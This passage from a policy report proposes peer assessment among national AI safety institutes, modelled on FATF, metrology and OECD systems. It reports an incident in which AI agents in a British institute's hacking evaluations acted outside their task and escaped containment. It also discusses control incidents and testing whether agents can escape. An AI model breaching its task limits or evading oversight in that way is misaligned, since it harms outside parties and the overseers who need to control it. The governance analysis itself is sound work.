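Public disclosure was faster than either timetable. But it depended on the British institute's willingness to embarrass itself, and staying silent would have been risky because people outside the institute had already encountered the agents. The Network can't count on the same openness about a failure that nobody else has seen.

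Peers would have been most useful before the incident. AISI says that open internet access had been common practice in such evaluations and that it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved. A visiting evaluator might have asked why access was still on, though one whose own institute did the same might have seen nothing odd. The visitor wouldn't have needed Mythos 5, since anyone can use a freely downloadable model to check whether a test environment blocks outside connections. Unequal access to models therefore limits a review of containment much less than a review of elicitation.

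A central office would be better at spreading the warning afterwards. It could tell the other nine at once, ask them to check old logs for similar behaviour, and circulate a temporary rule. This would require members to agree in advance on what they must report and when. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites as precedents the International Health Regulations, which require governments to report certain health threats within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which gives countries a common vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents.

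Mengesha also proposes a registry where companies, governments and others file their plans in advance, stating what would trigger a response and what they would then do. The institutes could adapt this for their own tests. One institute might promise to stop all similar runs and alert the office within 24 hours if an agent acted outside its task. The office could then notice if another member had promised to tell only its own minister.

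The United States may again be the first to offer a common definition. In October, three American agencies, including NIST, published voluntary practices for handling a "control incident", according to *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review. The practices define the term as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight without anyone directing it to. The piece argues that countries still lack a common record of such failures and near misses.

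Existing incident laws don't fill the gap, because they mostly apply to developers and miss a lot even there. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, observes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and voluntary disclosures. It recommends that the rules cover near misses and incidents during evaluations, require independent investigations of serious cases, and spread the lessons across the industry. It also suggests trying out legal protection for those who report early and candidly. The institutes might want similar protection among themselves, since one of them is also a regulator.

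The British institute, AISI, paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It was able to resume most of its work by 1 October. It described the changes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), hoping to help others. Other institutes and their governments can each decide whether to do the same.

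Developers have more power here than the Network does. Anthropic or OpenAI could refuse to switch off safeguards for any institute that can't contain an agent. That would probably change practice faster than a vote by the ten institute heads, but it wouldn't affect an institute that tests only downloadable models.

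## Combining the two: peer assessment against a common standard

A developer that wants to know whether an institute can contain an AI agent could rely on inspections by evaluators from other institutes, who would all use the same written standard. If developers inspected the test environments themselves, five developers checking ten institutes would make 50 inspections, and a company might hesitate to fail the government body that tests its models.

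Governments use the term "mutual evaluation" for a process in which experts from several members assess another member against a common standard, and a secretariat keeps the assessments consistent. It combines the questioning of peer review with the common standard of a central office. Officials have long worked roughly this way on money laundering, scientific measurement and chemical safety.

### How peers assess a country

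The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the global standard against money laundering and terrorist financing. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its 40 recommendations. The FATF assesses its own members, and nine regional bodies assess most of the others using the same method.

In each assessment, the assessors judge whether a country has the right laws ("technical compliance") and whether those laws work ("effectiveness"). A country might require companies to name their real owners, for instance, but never check the names. The assessors rate effectiveness on 11 outcomes.

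The steps below follow the procedures of the FATF as they stood in October 2024.

| When | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months before the visit | Country | Answers a questionnaire about changes to its laws |
| 4 months before | Country | Submits evidence that its system works |
| Visit, 13 to 16 working days | Assessors | Question officials and banks, and agree on preliminary ratings |
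| Next 13 weeks | Assessors and country | Write a draft, exchange comments and revise it |
| Next 3 weeks | Outside reviewers | Check the quality of the draft and its consistency with earlier reports |
| At least 9 weeks before the plenary | Assessors and country | Meet to settle their remaining disagreements |
| At least 29 weeks after the visit | Plenary of all members | Debates the main issues for three or four hours and adopts the report |

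The process takes about 14 months. The team usually has five or six assessors, including legal, financial and police experts, and all of them have passed a training course. They can ask to meet banks without government officials in the room, because bankers may not want to criticise a regulator who is present.

The secretariat writes up the technical analysis for the assessors and helps them interpret the standard as earlier plenaries did. Without this help, a strict team might fail a country for something a lenient team had accepted in another country. The assessors propose the ratings, and the plenary makes the final decision.

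Members can change the assessors' text only by consensus. A country that wants softer wording therefore has to persuade every other member, whereas in the EU's committee reviews it only has to withhold its agreement.

The FATF also requires every member to supply a minimum number of assessors and reviewers, set by a formula, to keep members from leaving the work to others. A member that hasn't supplied them by June 2031, when the current round ends, will have to pay for the shortfall.

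### What the grey list achieves

After an assessment, a country normally has three years to fix the main problems. The FATF follows countries with the weakest results more closely, such as those with low effectiveness on at least six of the 11 outcomes. These countries usually get a year to improve before they risk going on the public "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring.

The FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on its grey list in October 2024. The government agreed to an action plan, then improved access to information on who owns companies and increased prosecutions for money laundering. The FATF found the plan substantially complete in June 2026 and removed the country from the list that October, after a visit to check the reforms, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

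National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that being on the list doesn't by itself oblige American banks to apply extra checks to every customer with a link to the country. But banks consider the FATF's ratings when they decide how risky a customer is, and may turn some away. FinIntegrity points out that this gives local companies a reason to lobby their government to improve its controls, or at least its standing with the FATF.

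Listing seems to have a real financial cost. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimate that it cuts banking and capital inflows by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. A country that produces $20 billion a quarter would lose $260 million to $520 million. Only 40% to 70% of the loss comes back after a country leaves the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

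Some earlier studies found little or no effect, while Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, found a decline in foreign investment that varied a lot between countries. A strength of the newer estimate is that it is designed to separate the effect of the listing itself from that of what banks had already learned during the assessment. But it measures money moving through banks, and Lagarda and Verastegui are clear that it doesn't show whether money laundering fell.

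Countries have complied well with the FATF standards on passing laws, but poorly on nearly everything else. In its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards*, FATF (2022) counted 76% of countries as having satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. It credits its assessments for the increase, though it was judging its own work and had no comparison group. About half of the countries had adequate laws on revealing who owns companies, but only 9% applied them effectively. FATF admits that many countries take a "tick box" approach. Institutes could do the same if they write a good elicitation policy but don't give evaluators enough time to follow it.

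Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss of inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. In October 2026 the FATF's president said that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries had low effectiveness ratings, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. When a rating scale puts almost everyone in a group at the bottom, these countries can learn little from it about what to fix first.

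The FATF has tried to limit the damage. It gives priority to high-income countries, countries with larger financial sectors and its own members, and it normally gives the least developed countries two years instead of one. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that the FATF also agreed at the October meeting to tailor assessments to low-capacity countries.

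Politics is harder to remove. The experts who review listed countries are supposed to act independently of their own governments, but the final decision belongs to government delegations, which have allies and trading partners. Powerful countries do go through the process, and the October plenary adopted a report on the United States. But the threat works mainly on emerging economies, so the largest ones have less reason to listen.

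### Measurements that other laboratories check

National metrology institutes maintain their countries' standards for quantities such as mass, length and voltage. Since 1999 they have recognised one another's work under the CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (CIPM MRA). The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) runs the arrangement's central database.

An institute that wants foreign customers to trust its calibration of one-kilogram weights states how accurately it can calibrate them, say to within 0.1 milligrams. Metrologists call this statement a calibration and measurement capability. It describes the service customers can normally get from the institute, not its best result ever. BIPM's *Calibration and measurement capabilities in the context of the CIPM MRA* (2024) treats these claims, once reviewed and approved, as the outcome of the whole arrangement.

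To support its claim, the institute measures the same object as other institutes, and they compare the results using a consistency score like the one institutes A and B used earlier. The Austrian and Slovak institutes, for example, recently compared their 20-kilogram standards. The institute also has to show that it runs a sound quality system, so that its routine measurements will be as good as those it made for the comparison.

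Specialists from the institute's own region review its claim, and then specialists from other regions review it, as BIPM (2018) describes. This second review makes it harder for neighbours to approve one another's claims as a favour. A joint committee of the regional organisations approves the claim, and the BIPM publishes it.

The arrangement doesn't rank institutes or grade them overall. An institute can be excellent at measuring mass and make no claim about radiation, so a small country can take part with a few modest claims, as long as they are true.

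BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities* reports that the database contains 26,448 claims from 262 participants, supported by 1,290 key comparisons. These figures show that institutes use the system, but they don't measure how much trade it makes possible.

They also show how much work it creates. *Recommendations CIPM MRA Review* (2016) called for comparisons and the review of claims to be more efficient, and asked for someone to monitor each comparison through to completion and intervene when necessary. The BIPM says a newer online platform has helped to shorten reviews, but comparisons can still be slow. In November 2026 the BIPM announced the results of an Italian and Portuguese comparison of instruments that measure liquid density. The comparison's reference number includes the year 2020.

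Comparing kilogram measurements can take several years without much harm, but a comparison of AI agents that took that long would describe models that nobody used any more.

### Inspecting the inspectors

The OECD's drafting procedure gives countries common methods for testing chemicals, but a good method doesn't help if a laboratory makes up its results. In the 1970s, American inspectors found that a large testing company had done this. So Mutual Acceptance of Data, the OECD system under which countries accept one another's safety tests, also covers how laboratories work.

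Each government runs a programme whose inspectors visit laboratories and check finished studies against the raw records. Foreign inspectors couldn't visit every laboratory, so about once a decade a small team from other countries assesses the national programme instead. The team examines the programme's laws, staff and files, and watches its inspectors at work in a laboratory. A working party of the participating countries then discusses the team's report and can ask for improvements. Countries outside the OECD can also join, as Singapore, India and Brazil have.

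The OECD's savings estimate suggests that the system is worth having, although the estimate covers a wider programme, which the OECD itself runs.

The inspections can miss a weak test method, because a laboratory can keep perfect records of a study that is too crude to detect any harm. Fixing this requires a better method.

Governments also accept only the data, and each draws its own conclusions from it. After reading the same study of a pesticide, one government can ban the pesticide while another allows it. Ministers would probably never have agreed to a system that made them accept one another's conclusions.

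The institutes don't have laboratories to supervise yet, but they may soon have outside testers to supervise. The Network wrote its July 2026 guide for these testers, and governments may want somebody to check that they follow it. If each institute checked the testers in its own country, its peers could inspect how it did so, without ten institutes having to visit every company.

### What AI evaluation lacks

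These systems work, as far as they do, because they assess something fairly stable and because a good assessment is worth having.

| | Money laundering | Measurement | Chemical safety | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How stable is the subject? | Laws change slowly, criminals' methods faster | Very stable | Mostly stable | Models change within months |
| What does a good assessment bring? | Easier dealings with foreign banks | Foreign customers trust the certificates | Other countries accept the data | Little so far |
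| What does a bad one cost? | Possible grey-listing | The claim stays unpublished | Other countries may refuse the data | Nothing so far |

The biggest problem is keeping the object being measured stable. Two institutes that disagree about a weight can measure it again next year, but if they disagree about how well a model can hack, there is no known true value, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by then. The reference model suggested earlier could give the Network a fixed object of its own. A central office could keep that model unchanged for years, but it would have to keep the right prompts secret.

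The best reward for an institute that does well in a peer assessment would be access to models. A developer might agree to switch off safeguards for any institute whose containment measures other institutes had recently checked. Developers already decide which institutes to trust, so the assessments would give them better information but no new power. But developers might then become wary of poorly rated institutes, as banks are of grey-listed countries. An institute with a poor rating could lose access, fall further behind and get an even worse rating next time.

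### Would one institute accept another's results?

Mutual recognition means that members accept a test by one of them without repeating it. *Safer together*, which hoped for this, also suggested that institutes could specialise in different risks. But it warned that relying on one another for critical safety work could be harmful if political changes ended the cooperation. The American request in September 2026 to keep new models from Britain came close to that. A country that had left all hacking tests to the British institute would have had no results of its own.

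If members recognise one another's tests, they should probably follow the chemical system by accepting the data but drawing their own conclusions. Adan and colleagues also wanted to keep the question of how much risk is acceptable out of the Network, because the answer depends more on values than on evidence.

It is also easier to confirm that a model has a dangerous capability than that it lacks one. If the Japanese institute shows that a model can build a working cyberattack, and other institutes can read the logs, they have little reason to repeat the test. If it reports that the model can't, the model may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have prompted it badly.

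Suppose each institute has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If three institutes test the model independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8% (0.2³). If two of them accept the third's result instead, the chance is 20%. Institutes that share their methods will tend to make the same mistakes, so the chance that all three miss it would in practice be higher than 0.8%. Still, it makes sense to accept findings of danger readily and to repeat at least some of the reassuring ones.

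### A design for the Network

The following design is this report's own. The Network hasn't proposed it, and the numbers are invented. It borrows the FATF's decision rule, metrology's use of specific claims, and the OECD's separation of data from conclusions.

| Task | What peers judge | What an office drafts or stores | What stays in a small trusted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on methods | Whether a disputed practice works when they try it | The common text, its versions and any dissenting views | Elicitation techniques that would help attackers |
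| Comparing results | Each institute's claims about what it can test | Reference models, hidden questions and a public list of accepted claims | Results on unreleased models |
| Helping weaker members | Which improvement would help most | Templates, software and a fund for visits | Nothing |
| Passing on warnings | Afterwards, whether the institute contained the problem and told others in time | An alert system and a log of incidents | Details that would let someone repeat an attack |

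Each institute would choose which claims it wants other members to recognise. A small institute might claim that, on question-and-answer tests in Kiswahili, its score for a downloadable model is within eight points of the best any member can get. It wouldn't have to claim anything about agents. Peers would check the claim by running a joint test, reading some transcripts and visiting the institute. If they accepted the claim, the office would publish it.

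A claim would expire after two years, or sooner if it depended on a method that had clearly gone out of date. Metrology institutes can leave a good claim in place for much longer because the kilogram stays fixed, while AI models gain new capabilities.

Three evaluators from other institutes would visit the host for a week, along with someone from the office who had seen the other visits. They would use downloadable models, so nobody would need a developer's permission. To test containment, they could place a harmless dummy target outside the test environment and see whether an agent or a visitor could reach it.

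Five visits a year would cover all ten institutes in two years. If each assessor spends 15 working days on a visit, including preparation and writing, each institute would supply about 22 staff-days a year. Hosting might take another 30 staff-days every second year, an average of 15 a year. The total is about 37 staff-days a year, or 1.4% of the working time of a team of 12. The FATF's process would require far too much work from a team of this size.

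Mutual recognition could save the institutes as much time as the visits take. Including 15 days of the office's time, each visit takes 90 staff-days, so a full two-year cycle takes 900. If testing a model takes 30 staff-days and three institutes would each have tested it, two of them save 60 days in total by accepting the third's result. At that rate, 15 shared tests in two years would save as much time as the visits take, though the institutes would need somewhat more if they repeat some of the tests that gave reassuring results. That seems achievable for institutes that test many models, but a small institute that tests few would gain mainly from the advice.

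As in the FATF, the assessors' report would stand unless all members agreed to change it. Suppose an institute asks for softer wording, and each of the other nine has an 80% chance of agreeing out of politeness. All nine would agree only about 13% of the time (0.8⁹). If the institute could instead block the report until the wording suited it, it would nearly always get its way.

The office wouldn't publish a grey list or an overall ranking. Outsiders would see which claims peers had accepted, and an institute that failed could try again within six months, with borrowed staff if needed. This gives up most of the pressure that the FATF can apply, but the Network wants to keep its small members, and they are free to leave.

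I would make one exception. If peers find that an institute can't contain an agent, they should tell any developer whose model that institute is about to test with the safeguards off. An escaped agent can harm strangers, whereas poor elicitation of a model's capabilities mostly misleads the institute's own government.

Some methods are too dangerous to show every assessor. Adan and colleagues suggested sharing methods for national-security tests only among institutes whose governments already share intelligence and have suitable security. That would probably mean Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, which belong to the same intelligence alliance. These four could check one another's work and give the other six a short signed statement of what they had checked and whether they agreed. The other six couldn't verify the statement, but they would know that more than one government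 had checked the work. France or Japan might reasonably ask to join, so the group should have written conditions for membership.

Nothing here would stop a government from withholding a model or a result.

### Freezing the wrong methods

If peers had assessed the British institute's hacking tests in early 2026, they would probably have approved them. Open internet access was common practice then, so a standard based on what ten institutes did would have allowed it. Official approval might have made the institute less likely to question the setup, which failed in July.

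This is the best objection to the design, and it applies to much more than internet access. The Network has no common text on agents, and Adan and colleagues described evaluations as far from "solved". Once an institute has a good assessment, it has a reason to keep doing whatever earned it. An institute that tries a better but unfamiliar method risks losing a claim while the assessors work out whether the method is good. After a few years, all ten might be testing in the same outdated way, without the variety that institutes are supposed to learn from through peer review.

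The design reduces this danger by having assessors judge results where possible. An institute that gets within eight points of the best score keeps its claim, however it prompted the model. If another institute finds a better method, the best score rises and the others have to catch up. Institutes could also depart from the common text if they explained why, and the assessors would have to try the new method before rejecting it.

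That works for elicitation on downloadable models, but much less well elsewhere. Nobody can score how well an institute reads transcripts or chooses which dangers to test for. The dummy target shows whether today's agents can escape, but next year's may find another way out. On these points assessors would have to rely on the written standard, which may be wrong.

The Network should therefore start with rules unlikely to become bad advice, such as keeping complete logs, not tuning on the final questions and blocking internet access unless a test needs it. For unsettled methods, visitors could describe what they saw and suggest improvements without accepting or rejecting anything. Members could add claims about agents once they have a common text and several institutes have used it on at least two generations of models. This would postpone mutual recognition for the tests that matter most,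 but relying on a premature seal of approval would leave a developer or minister worse off than knowing that none existed.
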